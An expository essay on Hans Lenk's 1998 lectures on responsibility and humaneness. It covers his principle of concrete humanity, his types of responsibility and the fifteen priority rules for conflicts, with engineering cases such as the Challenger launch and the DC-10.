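# Hans Lenk's "Konkrete Humanität" (1998): Lectures on Responsibility and Humaneness

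## What is "Konkrete Humanität", and what does its principle ask?

*Konkrete Humanität* (1998) is a book of lectures on applied ethics by the German philosopher Hans Lenk. Its subtitle, *Vorlesungen über Verantwortung und Menschlichkeit*, means "lectures on responsibility and humaneness". Suhrkamp published the 492-page book as volume 1250 of its academic paperback series. Lenk studied mathematics, philosophy and sociology at Kiel, according to the book site Lesehits, and became a professor at Karlsruhe. *Technological Responsibility and the Humanities* (Lenk, 1999) describes Karlsruhe as the oldest technical university in Germany. Much of his ethics concerns the engineers and managers that such a university trains.

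Lenk published the lectures between two related books, *Einführung in die angewandte Ethik* (1997), an introduction to applied ethics, and *Albert Schweitzer – Ethik als konkrete Humanität* ("ethics as concrete humanity", 2000), a study of the theologian who became a doctor in Gabon. Two later papers give some idea of what the lectures contain. In *Responsibility and Technology* (2002), Lenk and his regular co-author Matthias Maring, a philosopher at Karlsruhe, cite the lectures for the principle in the book's title and for a classification of legal responsibility on pages 282–3. Lenk's article on responsibility for nature, *Naturverantwortung, Humanität und Lebensehrfurcht von Kant zu Schweitzer* (2019), argues at length that ethics is concrete humanity and cites both the lectures and the Schweitzer book for this idea.

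### Duties that conflict

The principle addresses an everyday problem in large technical organisations. An engineer has a contract and a supervisor and owes the firm some loyalty, but she also has a moral responsibility for the safety of people outside it. When her employer makes a risky decision, she may have to decide whether to warn the public. Lenk and Maring accept that taking a job creates real obligations and that keeping agreements has a moral side. But these obligations hold only *prima facie*, which means that they bind unless a stronger moral obligation overrides them.

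Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded 73 seconds after take-off in 1986, killing seven astronauts. The day before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the rocket manufacturer, had warned that the rubber sealing rings would break in the cold. Robert Lund, deputy director of the engineering department, supported them until a superior, Jerry Mason, told him, "Take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat." Lund then consented to the launch. The case is hard because Lund did what the role Mason had just given him seemed to require, so an ethics made up only of role duties offers little basis for criticizing him.

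### What "concrete" means

Lenk and Maring state the principle as the last of fifteen rules for ranking conflicting responsibilities. They write that practical humanity and humaneness, which they also call "concrete", should come before "abstract requirements and formal universal principles".

On a natural reading, an abstract requirement is one that a person can satisfy without knowing who will bear the consequences. A launch schedule and a clause in a professional code are both abstract in this sense. Lenk also targets formal universal principles, which is more surprising because they include some of the most respected parts of moral philosophy. One such principle is Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on a rule that they could will as a law for everyone. It tests the shape of a rule without reference to anyone's pain. Lenk would keep such tests, and he calls the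 Golden Rule a necessary formal condition of ethical action. He objects to people who treat a formal condition as sufficient and rule against the person in front of them on that basis.

Lenk quotes with approval the American philosopher William Frankena's line that morality is made for man, not man for morality. He amends it to say that morality is made for human beings as the ones who act responsibly, but that they are not the only ones it concerns. He also holds that neither a pure ethics of duty nor a pure ethics of consequences can stand alone, and he wants a mixture that fits moral intuitions and that people in an industrial society can use.

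The subtitle pairs responsibility with humaneness. The German word *Menschlichkeit* means both being human and being humane, and Lenk's view of human beings connects the two. Lenk and Maring hold that the capacity to bear responsibility distinguishes humans morally from other creatures. Lenk (2009), in *Umweltverträglichkeit und Menschenzuträglichkeit*, a book on responsibility for the environment, devotes a chapter to this claim and adds that knowledge and power create responsibility. On this view, a person who uses a role to avoid responsibility gives up part of what is distinctively human. A person who does take responsibility still has to consider how others fare. Without humaneness, a conscientious official could apply every regulation and harm everyone affected.

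In the closing thesis of the 2019 article, Lenk also puts the principle into Latin as *in dubio pro humanitate practica/concreta* ("when in doubt, for practical or concrete humanity"). The wording echoes *in dubio pro reo*, the rule that a criminal court must decide for the accused when doubt remains. A judge hears the evidence first and turns to that rule only if the evidence leaves the matter open. Someone who follows Lenk's maxim in the same spirit first finds out whom a decision affects and which duties bear on it. If it is still unclear what to do, she chooses the course that treats those affected humanely, even if that means departing from the schedule or the formal principle.

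She may not do so in every case. Lenk and Maring say that all fifteen of their rules hold only prima facie, so even this one gives way to a higher and more binding moral obligation. They put an individual's basic rights first, so kindness to one person does not justify violating the rights of another.

Their paper also gives a medical example, in which a doctor in an intensive care unit must judge whether a measure is reasonable for a patient's welfare, "under consideration of practical humanity". The doctor has a direct responsibility for the patient's life and limb. She also has what they call a formally higher responsibility, to medical ethics and to general moral rules such as the Fifth Commandment (the ban on killing, in the Lutheran and Catholic numbering). Lenk and Maring use the case to show that several kinds of responsibility can apply to one decision, and they do not say what the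 doctor should do.

The principle can still be applied to this case. Suppose the measure would prolong the patient's dying by a few days, most of them painful. A doctor who reasoned from the commandment alone would ask whether leaving out the measure counts as killing, while a doctor who put concrete humanity first would ask what the measure would do to this patient. The commandment would still bind the second doctor prima facie, and she would need a strong reason to go near its limits. But she could not settle the matter by reciting either the commandment or the word "humanity". The Schweitzer material partly answers the difficulty with "humanity".

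### Schweitzer's reverence for life, with corrections

Lenk calls Schweitzer the first bioethicist and draws heavily on him. Schweitzer had been searching for a basic principle of ethics when he travelled by canoe on the Ogowe river in Gabon in September 1915. At sunset on the third day, as the boat passed through a herd of hippopotamuses, the phrase "reverence for life" came to him, though Lenk points out that he had already used it in a Strasbourg lecture in 1912. His reasoning is roughly that I find a will to live in myself and respect it. The same will is at work in every other living thing, so I must respect it there too and show that respect in what I do. It is good to promote life and evil to harm or hinder it needlessly.

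Lenk takes from this the demand for active help rather than merely inward sympathy with all creation. He also finds his key word, "humanity", in Schweitzer, who called the ideal of humanity the basic ethical element of true culture and, in statements of 1961 and 1964, attributed world-historical importance to the attitude of humanity. Lenk considers Schweitzer a genius of ethical practice but thinks his theory never became coherent, and corrects it at three points.

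Schweitzer wanted responsibility to extend without limit to everything that lives. Lenk objects that a person who is responsible towards everything is not specifically responsible towards anyone. He compares such a person to a politician who announces that he takes "full responsibility" and so commits himself to nothing anyone could check. The objection is a good one, and Schweitzer seems to have seen the problem himself. In ethical notes he left unpublished, he confined the active duty to life within one's own sphere of action. Lenk adopts this restriction and calls it necessary. Much of what he means by "concrete" is that the duty concerns beings a person can actually reach.

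Because Schweitzer refused to rank one life above another, he also felt guilty about feeding fish to a pelican, and he thought of himself as a murderer of bacteria for curing people. Lenk finds the guilt unnecessary. He says only needless killing is unethical, so a doctor who kills bacteria to save a patient has no reason to reproach herself. He agrees with Schweitzer that we should judge conscientiously where need ends, and he leaves open whether people who could live on plants ought to do so.

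Schweitzer's derivation has a deeper fault. It is at best a fact that I have a will to live and that a hippopotamus has one. Lenk doubts even that much, since "will" in the ordinary sense presupposes awareness and aims, which many living things lack. But even if these are facts, no "ought" follows from them by logic alone. Schweitzer could assume from the start that we should revere the will to live wherever it occurs, but then he would be arguing in a circle. He could appeal to a mystical experience of unity with other life, as he eventually did, but that experience is just another fact. Or he could add a separate norm, for instance that we should judge an action as if we might change places with those it affects. Lenk lists this last option without much enthusiasm, but it is the only one that works logically. Reverence for life would then depend on a further principle and could no longer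 be the source of all the others.

The third correction is that a single supreme principle is not enough. The strongest evidence is that Schweitzer's own principle led him, in sermons of about 1920, to urge people to bring as much human life into the world as possible. Lenk remarks that this was consistent, but Schweitzer did not yet see what overpopulation might do to people and other living things, and reverence for life contains no rule for limiting births. In practice, Schweitzer had always relied on other norms as well. The historian of philosophy Herbert Spiegelberg found one of them in his writings, that good fortune creates obligations. Lenk would openly add others, such as justice, fairness, tolerance and the Golden Rule, together with practical rules for applying them. He admits that Schweitzer's ethics would then lose some of its impressive simplicity.

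If no single principle can support a whole ethics, concrete humanity cannot either. Lenk seems to accept this. He presents normative ethics as something people design and keep improving, and in his work with Maring the principle is one rule among fifteen.

### Duties to beings that have none

If concrete humanity means humane treatment of those affected, its scope depends on who counts as affected. On the traditional view, which Lenk takes from Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals*, only human beings do. Kant argues that a duty to someone is a constraint that comes from that someone's will. Only a person can impose such a constraint, and human beings are the only persons we know from experience, so human beings have duties only to human beings. On this view, someone who believes that he has a duty *to* his horse has confused it with a duty *with regard to* the horse. Kant still considers cruelty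 to animals wrong, because it dulls a person's sympathy, which serves morality among human beings. The duty to refrain from such cruelty is one that a person owes to himself.

Lenk accepts that only humans can take on obligations, and that ethics will always be a human affair in that sense. But he denies that obligations can therefore be owed only to humans, since bearing a duty is different from being owed one. He asks whether a Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, might torture as many animals as he liked. The question is awkward for Kant. Kant can still say that Crusoe owes it to himself to keep his sympathy alive, but he described that sympathy as useful in dealing with other people, and there are none on the island. In this explanation, what the animal feels matters only through its effect on Crusoe's character, whereas most people would say the wrong lies in what is done to the animal.

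Lenk adds a positive argument from power, which he shares with Hans Jonas, the philosopher who wrote *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979). Technology has put whole species and ecosystems at the mercy of human decisions. Jonas argued that power over something that depends on you brings an obligation to look after it. The duty is one-sided because the dependent party can do nothing in return. Lenk (1981), a lecture to a society for legal policy, had already discussed technological power as a challenge to ethics. The argument explains why the question has become urgent, but it does not quite prove that the duty is owed to the species or the forest, since a trustee can have power over a painting and owe his duty to the owner.

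Lenk offers two ways to describe beings to whom we have duties but who have none themselves, and says that one may take both. We can ascribe "quasi-rights" to them, which human representatives would have to assert, much as a guardian acts for a small child. Or we can give up the symmetry between rights and duties. Dieter Birnbacher, a German philosopher of environmental ethics, keeps a symmetry in which X has a right against Y whenever Y has a duty to X. Lenk prefers not to follow him. He objects that full symmetry would impose duties on animals, and recalls the old trials in which courts condemned animals to death for killing people.

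The objection depends on confusing two claims. The first is Birnbacher's formula, under which my duty to a dog gives the dog a right against me. This does not imply that the dog has duties to anyone. The second, which would lead to animal trials, is that only those who have duties can have rights. Lenk has to reject the second claim, but he can still keep Birnbacher's formula. He has a better point against Birnbacher, who reserves duties *to* non-human nature for creatures that can suffer. Lenk finds it arbitrary that harm to a living thing without a nervous system should have no moral weight at all.

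Lawmakers can act before philosophers settle this. Michael Bartsch, a lawyer who taught seminars on Kant's philosophy of law with Lenk, wrote to him around 1981 that a legislature can easily create duties without corresponding rights. It can forbid the torture of animals or the import of ivory, and authorities then enforce the ban. Bartsch wanted such laws to require only that people refrain from harm, except where earlier human action had created the danger, so nobody would have had a duty to rescue the dinosaurs. Lenk also cites the German animal protection act of 1998, which describes animals as "fellow creatures" and forbids anyone to hurt them without reasonable cause, though he calls "reasonable cause" a very elastic expression.

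Lenk eventually grants a prima facie entitlement to exist to living things, including ecosystems, that maintain themselves in exchange with their surroundings. Anyone who wants to destroy one needs a particular justification, though he makes an exception for pathogens such as the smallpox virus. The full Latin maxim therefore continues *etiam pro creaturis et in systemis*, "also for creatures and in systems". Lenk had already called this wider morality more "humane" than one that considers only human interests. In his 2019 English book *Not a Long Way to Concrete Humanity?*, he asks people to learn humane conduct towards societies, other species and the Earth as well as each other.

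### Does the principle have content of its own?

A sceptic may suspect that the word "humanity" does not help anyone decide what to do. Two doctors can disagree about whether to switch off a ventilator, and each can sincerely claim humanity for her side. The comparison with the criminal court fails here because a doctor who decides "for humanity" may still not know which treatment to choose, whereas a judge who decides for the accused knows the verdict.

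Lenk's best available reply is one he gives on Schweitzer's behalf. Schweitzer's "compass ethics" indicates a direction, but each person still has to decide. Practical rules can make that decision easier but cannot replace it, and Lenk locates a good part of human freedom and dignity in having to decide for oneself. If it is acceptable for reverence for life to leave the decision to the individual, it should be acceptable for concrete humanity too.

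The principle imposes constraints that a merely kindly attitude would not. It rules out the familiar excuse that someone was only acting in a role. Lund could not defend his consent to the launch by saying that Mason had asked him to decide as a manager, because that defence leaves out the seven people on board. The prima facie entitlement to exist also puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to destroy something living.

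Lenk does not provide a measure of humane treatment. For a patient in intensive care, one can at least begin with pain and with what the patient wants, but an ecosystem lacks even these starting points. A river does not suffer, so treating it humanely can only mean something like preserving it. Lenk also allows people to use a living system merely as a means if a more highly valued system, life or cultural goal gives them good grounds, but he does not explain how to establish which is more highly valued. The principle "for concrete humanity" is therefore most useful when the conflict is between a living being and a mere rule or schedule. It does not help people choose between patients, or between a village and a forest.

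## What kinds of responsibility does Lenk distinguish?

A person who wants to treat others humanely still has to know what she must answer for, and to whom. The word "responsible" leaves both open until someone spells them out, so Lenk analyses responsibility as a relation with several places to fill. Lenk and Maring name six. Their example is an engineer who designs a dam or a bridge, and the dam can fill all six places:

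- Someone bears the responsibility. Here it is the engineer, or the firm she works for.
- She bears it for something, namely the design and whatever follows if the dam breaks.
- She owes an account to an addressee, who may be her supervisor, her employer, the client or the general public, including the people who live downstream.
- A judging authority, such as a court or a licensing office, decides whether her account is good enough.
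- The authority applies a standard. For a dam this would cover technical correctness, safety, cost and feasibility.
- All this holds within a field of action. The engineer answers for the design, but not for an operator who keeps the sluices shut during a flood thirty years later.

In an earlier project report, *Types of Responsibility and Responsibility Conflicts in Science and Technology*, Lenk and Maring point out that the addressee and the authority need not be the same. The engineer owes the villagers below the dam an account, but a court may decide whether it is adequate. Many quarrels about responsibility arise because people fill the places differently. An engineer may say that she kept to the budget and satisfied her client, while a villager may say that she flooded his house. Both can be right, because each has a different addressee and standard in mind.

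Lenk also distinguishes describing someone as responsible from holding her responsible. An investigator who traces the break to an engineer's wrong calculation describes her as responsible, while a court that orders her to pay holds her responsible. According to Lenk and Maring, in both cases the person must have caused the event or at least have been able to intervene. Parents can answer for damage their child did because they could have kept watch.

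### The four main types

The most general type is action responsibility, which concerns the results of what a person does or fails to do. Lenk and Maring regard it as a formal pattern that still needs content. If we know only that the engineer's drawings caused the dam to collapse, we do not know what, if anything, she did wrong. To find out, we need norms from her role, from morality or from the law. Role and task responsibility, universal moral responsibility and legal responsibility are therefore three ways of giving action responsibility specific content.

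Action responsibility includes responsibility for omissions. Lenk and Maring stress this negative side because people usually ask who was responsible after something has gone wrong. A dam may break, for example, because someone miscalculated the loads, worked carelessly or bought cheap material. In a 2008 lecture on engineers, which Maring published in *Verantwortung in Technik und Ökonomie* (2009), Lenk describes prevention as a combination of acting and refraining. His example is an engineer who carries out inspections to keep something from happening, and who can fail simply by not looking.

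Role and task responsibility comes with a job, an office or an assigned task. Some of it is formal, like the dam designer's contractual duty to deliver her drawings on time. Some is informal and rests on habit or agreement. Lenk mentions the loyalty that politicians feel towards an elder statesman. Similarly, most engineers in a design office would expect a colleague to speak up if she noticed a mistake in their figures.

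Universal moral responsibility concerns the people and other living beings whose well-being an act affects. It is universal because it would bind anyone in the same situation, but this does not mean that everyone is responsible for everything. Nobody can delegate it. An engineer working on a dam can have an assistant do the load calculations, but she remains morally responsible for the people living below it.

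This responsibility is direct when a person's own act affects someone in the situation at hand. It is indirect when the consequences are remote and may also depend on what other people do. Lenk and Maring illustrate the indirect kind with a Turkish DC-10 airliner that crashed near Paris in 1974. Two years earlier, three inspectors at the Long Beach plant had approved modifications to the cargo door's dangerous locking system, although nobody had worked on the doors. The inspectors were co-responsible for the deaths, even though they were far from the passengers in time and place and others had contributed to the danger.

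Lenk and Maring leave discussion of the kinds of legal responsibility to the 1998 lectures. Lenk's 1998 article *Distributability Problems and Challenges to the Future Resolution of Responsibility Conflicts* describes some differences between legal and moral responsibility. German civil law makes a company liable to outsiders for what people do on its behalf, but German criminal law does not. Under European product liability rules agreed in 1985, a producer may have to pay for damage it neither intended nor caused through negligence, whereas someone judging the producer morally would normally consider both intent and negligence.

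One act can fall under all these types of responsibility because they are perspectives on it. When a DC-10 inspector stamped the approval for an inspection he hadn't done, his action concealed an omission. He failed in his role because inspecting was his job. He also failed morally because he put passengers in danger, and he might have been prosecuted for the false record. An act can also satisfy one type of responsibility and violate another, which creates conflicts like the one between an engineer's loyalty to her firm and the safety of the public.

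The types overlap even as concepts. Keeping agreements is partly a moral matter, so an engineer who neglects her job usually also does something morally wrong. Lenk and Maring also place care for a dependent person under both role and moral responsibility. A parent who feeds a child is fulfilling a parent's role, but the child's hunger would give anyone in the parent's position a reason to do the same.

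### What the 1998 book added

The four types are older than *Konkrete Humanität*. Lenk and Maring (1996), in *Technikbewertung*, list all four and refer readers to Lenk's *Zwischen Wissenschaft und Ethik* (1992) and, for an earlier version, to *Technik und Ethik* (1987), which Lenk edited with Günter Ropohl, a philosopher of technology. They also cite the lectures, then still in press, but only for the demand that an ethics of responsibility should take concrete humanity seriously. In his summer 1998 article, Lenk still referred readers to his 1991 and 1992 publications for a finer analysis of the types.

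By the 2020s Lenk's list had grown to include pedagogical responsibility, system responsibility, a "meta-responsibility" that concerns how we think about responsibility itself, and a "composite" responsibility that joins several kinds. The evidence supports crediting the lectures with at most one of these four, even though they fall between the short list and the long one.

Lenk and Maring mentioned pedagogical responsibility alongside religious responsibility in 2002, without tracing it to the book. The term "system responsibility" predates the book. Lenk and Maring reported in 1996 that Bernd Beier, president of a society for medical computer law, had called for system responsibility at a parliamentary hearing, and they complained that he did not explain what he meant. None of these papers connects meta-responsibility with the lectures.

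Composite responsibility is the kind most clearly linked to the 1998 book. In the 2008 lecture in Maring's volume, Lenk says that several kinds of responsibility can combine in a particular situation into one practical responsibility, which concerns concrete humanity. He refers to the 1998 book for the details, so he discussed the idea there, though he may have had it earlier. The idea is a useful addition to a list of types. For example, a dam designer who discovers a flaw has a single decision to make, even though she may have a contract, legal duties and a moral responsibility to the villagers.

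### Water in the barrel

Most engineers work in groups, and it is often unclear how much each member has to answer for. Lenk likes to introduce the problem with a story from the economist W. A. Jöhr. The wine-growers of a village wanted to thank their clergyman with a barrel of wine, and each agreed to contribute two litres of his best. When someone tapped the barrel at the celebration, the clergyman's first glass contained pure water.

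Each grower presumably thought that nobody would notice two litres of water in a barrel of good wine. If only one of a hundred growers had cheated, he would have been right, because he would have diluted the wine by only one per cent. Lenk asks who is responsible when they all cheat. It could be everybody, nobody in particular, or each to a certain degree.

The story combines two problems that Lenk and Maring distinguish. The first is the watering-down problem (*Verwässerungsproblem*), in which each person seems less responsible as more people take part. The second is the cumulation problem, in which contributions that do little or no harm individually add up to serious harm. Lenk's usual example of the second is the pollution that damaged Europe's forests.

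Lenk replies to the watering-down problem that people can share moral responsibility but cannot divide it. Compensation can be divided, so if the hundred growers have to replace the wine, each owes two litres and the matter is settled. But a grower who poured water into the barrel is no less a cheat because his neighbour did the same. This seems right, and it explains why "everyone else did it too" is a poor excuse.

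The barrel is an easy case, though, because every grower had promised wine, so anyone who poured in water did wrong even if the clergyman never found out. A factory that keeps its emissions below the legal limit has broken no promise, but the forest may still die. Lenk recognises that such cases are difficult for the law, which permits each of the emissions that together do the damage.

Lenk considers a rule that Japan adopted after the Minamata disease, a mass mercury poisoning caused by industrial waste. Polluters in the area are held responsible for a statistically estimated share of the harm unless they can prove that their emissions are harmless. Lenk values the rule because authorities can apply it in practice, but he objects that being nearby does not prove that a polluter caused the harm. He also recommends financial incentives and clear property rights in public goods, and expects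 little from appeals to conscience alone.

### Power and the size of the group

Lenk claims that a group member's responsibility grows with power, influence and knowledge. A director therefore normally has more to answer for than a clerk, and someone who could not have influenced the outcome has nothing to answer for. He also claims that no member's share of moral responsibility disappears just because the group is large, and he calls the failure to see this "Large Committee Irresponsibility". With Earl MacCormac, a former science adviser to North Carolina, he had begun to work on models that assign responsibility by how central a person's position is, but he admits that there is "still much work to be done" before the two claims can be combined.

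Taken literally, the two claims conflict. Lenk writes that people are co-responsible in proportion to their practical influence. If votes are equal, each member has a fifth of the influence on a committee of five and a five-hundredth on a committee of five hundred. Each member's responsibility would then be a hundred times smaller on the larger committee and would approach zero as more members joined, which the second claim rules out.

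Lenk suggests part of a solution when he says that comparisons suit moral responsibility better than percentages do. There is then no fixed total to divide, so a committee's chair can bear more responsibility than an ordinary member, and the ordinary member need not bear less because hundreds of others voted with him. But this works only if "influence" means something other than a fraction of the votes. It could mean what a member was able to do, such as ask for the test results, vote against the plan or warn someone outside. A member of a committee of five hundred can do most of these things as well as a member of a committee of five. Lenk comes close to this reading when he counts anyone who could disturb the system they take part in as co-responsible.

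Even this does not cover the wine-growers. One honest man could not have saved the barrel, because his two litres would only have tinted the water. Each grower is mainly responsible for breaking his own promise, and that responsibility does not depend on his power over the result. The two claims are compatible if everyone who takes part bears some minimum responsibility, and those with more power and knowledge bear more.

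Lenk does not say what justifies this minimum when nobody has made a promise, or how to weigh power against knowledge when different people have them. The DC-10 inspectors were well placed to know that nobody had worked on the doors but had little authority, while the managers above them had the authority but may not have known about the false approvals.

Lenk also holds that people are not morally responsible for what they did not and could not know, even if they caused it and have to pay for it. In large technical projects, where side effects are hard to foresee, this would excuse a great deal. He is therefore interested in a 1985 article on the DC-10 by the philosopher Paul Thompson, which argues that exposing someone to a risk is itself an act. An engineer who cannot foresee a particular accident may still know that she is risking other people's lives, and she can be held responsible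 for taking that risk.

### Responsibility that belongs to the company

Lenk separates the question of how much each member of an organisation answers for from the question of whether the organisation bears a responsibility of its own. A director who votes to ignore a dangerous fault is co-responsible for the decision, and Lenk thinks the company can be responsible as well. His example is Convair, whose management failed to correct dangerous conditions in the DC-10.

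Lenk and Maring base this view on the idea that organisations act in a secondary sense. A parliament can pass a law only if its members vote, but voting is not the same as passing a law, and no member can pass one alone. Similarly, a company acts only through people, but its actions are distinct from those of any one person and have equally real effects.

Lenk and Maring's most persuasive case is the American firm Manville, which produced asbestos in the 1930s. The firm's leaders knew that asbestos harmed the workers but did not tell them, and many developed asbestosis or lung cancer. By the time the victims could take legal action, the board had long since changed, and nobody could fairly blame the new directors for what their predecessors had hidden. Lenk and Maring suggest that the firm was still morally responsible to the victims, even if its legal liability was unclear. By their account,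 it eventually had to stay in business and use its profits from before the settlement began to compensate survivors and the families of the dead.

One could reply that debts also outlast the people who ran them up, and that a firm should pay them whether or not it is a moral agent. Lenk and Maring have a second argument, which does not require a company to be a person in any metaphysical sense. They say that what matters is influencing how companies behave, and that public shaming can do this where the law does not reach. In June 1995, for example, protests and a consumer boycott stopped an oil company from sinking its Brent Spar platform in the Atlantic. This is a good reason to blame companies, but it does not show that they deserve blame, since blaming an innocent party can be useful too. Lenk and Maring may sense the difficulty, because they often call corporate responsibility "moral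 or analogous to moral".

They are firmer that corporate responsibility does not replace personal responsibility. They say it would be empty without the responsibility of the people inside the organisation. Even at Manville, where the guilty directors had gone, the new directors had to decide what the firm would do for the victims, and they were personally responsible for that decision.

Lenk holds that a company can be responsible without being a person, but he denies that a computer system can. The German computer scientist Klaus Haefner argued in 1984 that no individual could follow all the decisions in a complex system any more, so responsibility lay "within the system". Lenk answers that people could then evade their own responsibility by claiming that "the system did it". Lenk and Maring call it absurd to attribute moral responsibility to computers, which are not moral beings, and hold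 that humans must bear full responsibility for how they use them. In their earlier report, they ask "but which human beings?" and suggest the programmer, the director of the computing centre, the entrepreneur and the politician, without choosing among them. They also need to explain why a computer has to be a moral being to be responsible when a company does not. They could say that a company consists of people who can respond to blame, whereas a computer does not, but they leave the point undeveloped and concede that their thesis needs more work.

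## Which responsibility comes first when they conflict?

An engineer may know every kind of responsibility she bears and still not know what to do when two of them conflict. Professional codes of ethics do not always help. In *Engineering, Management, and Ethics*, Lenk and Maring describe a collection of about 450 codes and oaths, mostly American. These codes suit self-employed engineers and top managers better than employees, but most engineers are employees. Lenk and Maring want codes to state which duties come first. They also wrote their own priority rules, and the 2002 version has fifteen.

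### The fifteen rules

The first five rules rank rights, harm and utility. Lenk and Maring adapted rules 1 to 4 from a 1985 book by the American business ethicist Patricia Werhane.

1. An individual's basic human rights, legal and moral, have absolute priority. They are inalienable and override considerations of utility.
2. A compromise must take everyone's interests into account to the same extent.
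3. After considering each party's moral rights, choose the solution that does the least damage or brings the most benefit to all.
4. Only then weigh benefits against possible harm. In general, inalienable rights come before avoiding harm, and avoiding harm comes before utility.
5. If a conflict has no practical solution, look for a fair compromise, which spreads burdens and benefits about equally or in a proportion one can justify.

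Rule 3 leaves open whether to limit damage or increase benefit, and rule 4 gives priority to limiting damage. This excludes the reasoning Ford applied to the Pinto, a small American car built from 1971. Its fuel tank could tear open in a rear-end collision, and an eleven-dollar plastic buffer would have protected it. Lenk's essay on technical disasters, *Einige Technik-Katastrophen im Lichte der Ingenieurethik*, reproduces the cost-benefit table behind the decision to leave the buffer out. The table prices 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 injuries at $67,000 each and 2,100 wrecked cars at $700 each, for a total of $49.5 million. Fitting an eleven-dollar part to 11 million cars and 1.5 million trucks would have cost $137 million. The inclusion of trucks suggests that the table covered more than the Pinto, but it still treats a death as one cost among others, whereas rules 1 and 4 put the passengers'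 lives ahead of any saving.

Taken literally, rule 4 would also require every safety device anyone could invent, whatever it cost. But in the same paper Lenk and Maring say that professionals should avoid disasters as far as possible "at a reasonable cost", so expense must count somewhere, though the rules do not specify where.

The next four rules rank types of responsibility:

6. General moral responsibility comes before limited obligations that are not moral.
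7. Universal moral responsibility generally comes before role and task responsibility.
8. Direct moral responsibility usually comes before indirect responsibility for remote consequences, because face-to-face situations can be urgent. Very large or lasting consequences may reverse this order.
9. Personal moral responsibility comes before corporate responsibility.

Rules 10 to 14 concern public welfare, safety, the environment and the economy:

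10. Public welfare and the common good come before all particular interests.
11. Safety comes before technical function and economy.
12. Planners must distinguish global, continental, regional and local effects on the environment. Compatibility that is critical to a whole system is paramount, and the sustainable development of ecosystems is pressing at every level.
13. Urgent ecological needs, such as sustainability, come before economic utility.
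14. Human and social compatibility comes before compatibility with the environment, nature or species when they conflict, though people should try to find sensible compromises. It also comes before efficiency and utility.

The last rule stands apart from these groups:

15. Practical or concrete humanity comes before abstract requirements and formal universal principles.

### How the list grew

Lenk and Maring's earlier project report, which cites nothing later than 1992, lists only ten rules. The list ends with the common good, followed by an unnumbered sentence on safety from the German technical standard DIN 31000. Neither the environment nor concrete humanity appears. *Engineering, Management, and Ethics*, which cites nothing later than 1995, still gives the number of rules as ten but lists seventeen. The additions include the environmental rules and, at the end, concrete humanity. The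 fifteen rules of 2002 are these seventeen with two pairs merged. By the 2020s Lenk had expanded the list to twenty, mainly by adding rules about future generations and their freedom of choice.

None of these papers attributes a numbered list to *Konkrete Humanität*. Lenk and Maring cite the book only at rule 15 of their fifteen, so one can credit it with that principle but not with any particular ranking of the rules.

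The versions also differ in how binding the rules are. The lists of ten and fifteen are presented as sequences of rules that hold only prima facie. The list of seventeen is explicitly in no systematic order, and its first four rules seem to be exempt from being overruled. This exemption would make better sense of rule 1, since a right with "absolute priority" should not give way to anything. If rule 1 can give way, it is most likely to another person's basic right. Both early versions of rule 2 call for a compromise in this case, when equally important basic rights conflict and no solution is in sight.

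### The evening before the Challenger launch

According to Lenk, engineers at Morton Thiokol had pointed out the problem with Challenger's sealing rings for years. On the evening before the launch, they expected temperatures below freezing. In a telephone conference with NASA, the project leader, Allan McDonald, and the seal expert, Roger Boisjoly, advised against launching. NASA's project manager, Larry Mulloy, pressed for a launch and pointed out that no temperature limit applied. The two sides interrupted the conference, and during the firm's internal discussion, Mason made his "management hat" remark and Lund gave in. Mulloy then reported the firm's approval to his superiors without mentioning its doubts.

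The philosopher Klaus Kornwachs (2004) writes in *Ethics and Engineering* that a NASA manager made the remark about the hats to Boisjoly, and cites a German magazine. Lenk's version is more detailed and makes better sense, because Lund could approve the launch as a manager, while Boisjoly had no management role.

Under rule 7, Lund should not have consented to the launch. As a manager he owed loyalty to the firm, but his moral responsibility for the crew came first. Rule 11 leads to the same result, because launching served schedule and business interests but put safety at risk. Rule 9 also did not allow him to leave the decision to the company.

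Some of the other rules help less. NASA is a public agency, so Mulloy could have claimed under rule 10 that a punctual launch served public welfare. Rule 1 protects the astronauts' lives, but someone might object that astronauts accept danger. That objection would hold only if the astronauts knew about this particular danger.

The case looks easy partly because we know how the flight ended. Before the launch, the two sides disagreed about the facts. Mulloy could have agreed that safety comes first and still denied that the cold made the launch unsafe, and the fifteen rules set no standard for how much evidence of danger is enough. The earlier lists are better here because they include the DIN standard's provision that safety takes precedence over economy "in case of doubt". But someone can raise a doubt about any launch, so some doubts have to count for more than others. A warning from the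 firm's own expert about a specific part should count for a great deal, especially when the alternative is to wait for warmer weather.

The rules give less guidance on whether McDonald and Boisjoly, whose objections had been overruled, should have gone to the press that night. Lenk compares them with three engineers who found serious faults in the automatic train control of BART, the rapid transit system around San Francisco Bay. Their superiors dismissed the warnings, so the engineers went to the board, and a board member informed the local press. BART fired all three without severance pay. A safety system failure later caused a train crash that injured several people. Six years later, an association of electrical engineers gave each of the three a certificate and $750.

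Rule 10 puts public welfare above every particular interest, which would seem to include an engineer's job and the income her family lives on. Lenk does not go that far. He considers it debatable whether engineers who fail to act heroically have failed morally, and is sure only that law and ethics should prevent such dismissals in future. The list ranks duties but does not specify how much a person must give up to fulfil the highest one.

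### A dam, a town and a valley

The Challenger case involved a conflict between human lives and a schedule. A harder example, which is not Lenk's, is a dam that would supply a town with drinking water but destroy the ecosystem of a river valley. Rule 12 calls system-critical environmental compatibility paramount, while rule 14 puts human and social compatibility ahead of the environment. If the rules are applied in order, rule 12 comes first and the dam should not be built, whereas under the ranking stated in rule 14 it should be.

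Among the ways of resolving conflicts, Kornwachs lists the legal maxim that a specific law comes before a general one. Rule 14 is the more specific here because it names the conflict between people and nature. In an earlier wording of rule 12, in *Engineering, Management, and Ethics*, Lenk and Maring say that system-critical compatibility, and usually the more comprehensive kind, should "stay in front". This is most naturally read as ranking environmental concerns against each other. It would forbid saving a village pond by draining a wetland on which a whole region depends. On this reading, "paramount" means highest among environmental concerns, and the two rules no longer contradict each other.

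This favours the town only if it really needs the water. If people are falling ill because they have no other safe supply, rule 1 arguably settles the matter before rule 12 or rule 14 applies. If the water is for a golf resort, the benefit is economic and rule 13 protects the valley. Lenk makes a similar distinction explicit in his list from the 2020s, where sustainability comes before economic use except in emergencies such as famine or an epidemic.

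The case gets harder again if people depend on the valley. Farmers who would lose their land have rights too, so rules 2 and 5 require a fair settlement with them. If the dam would also ruin fishing for a hundred thousand people downstream, human welfare counts on both sides, and rule 14 cannot settle the conflict. The downstream harm has less weight under rule 8 because it is remote, but it may also be large and permanent, which would give it more.

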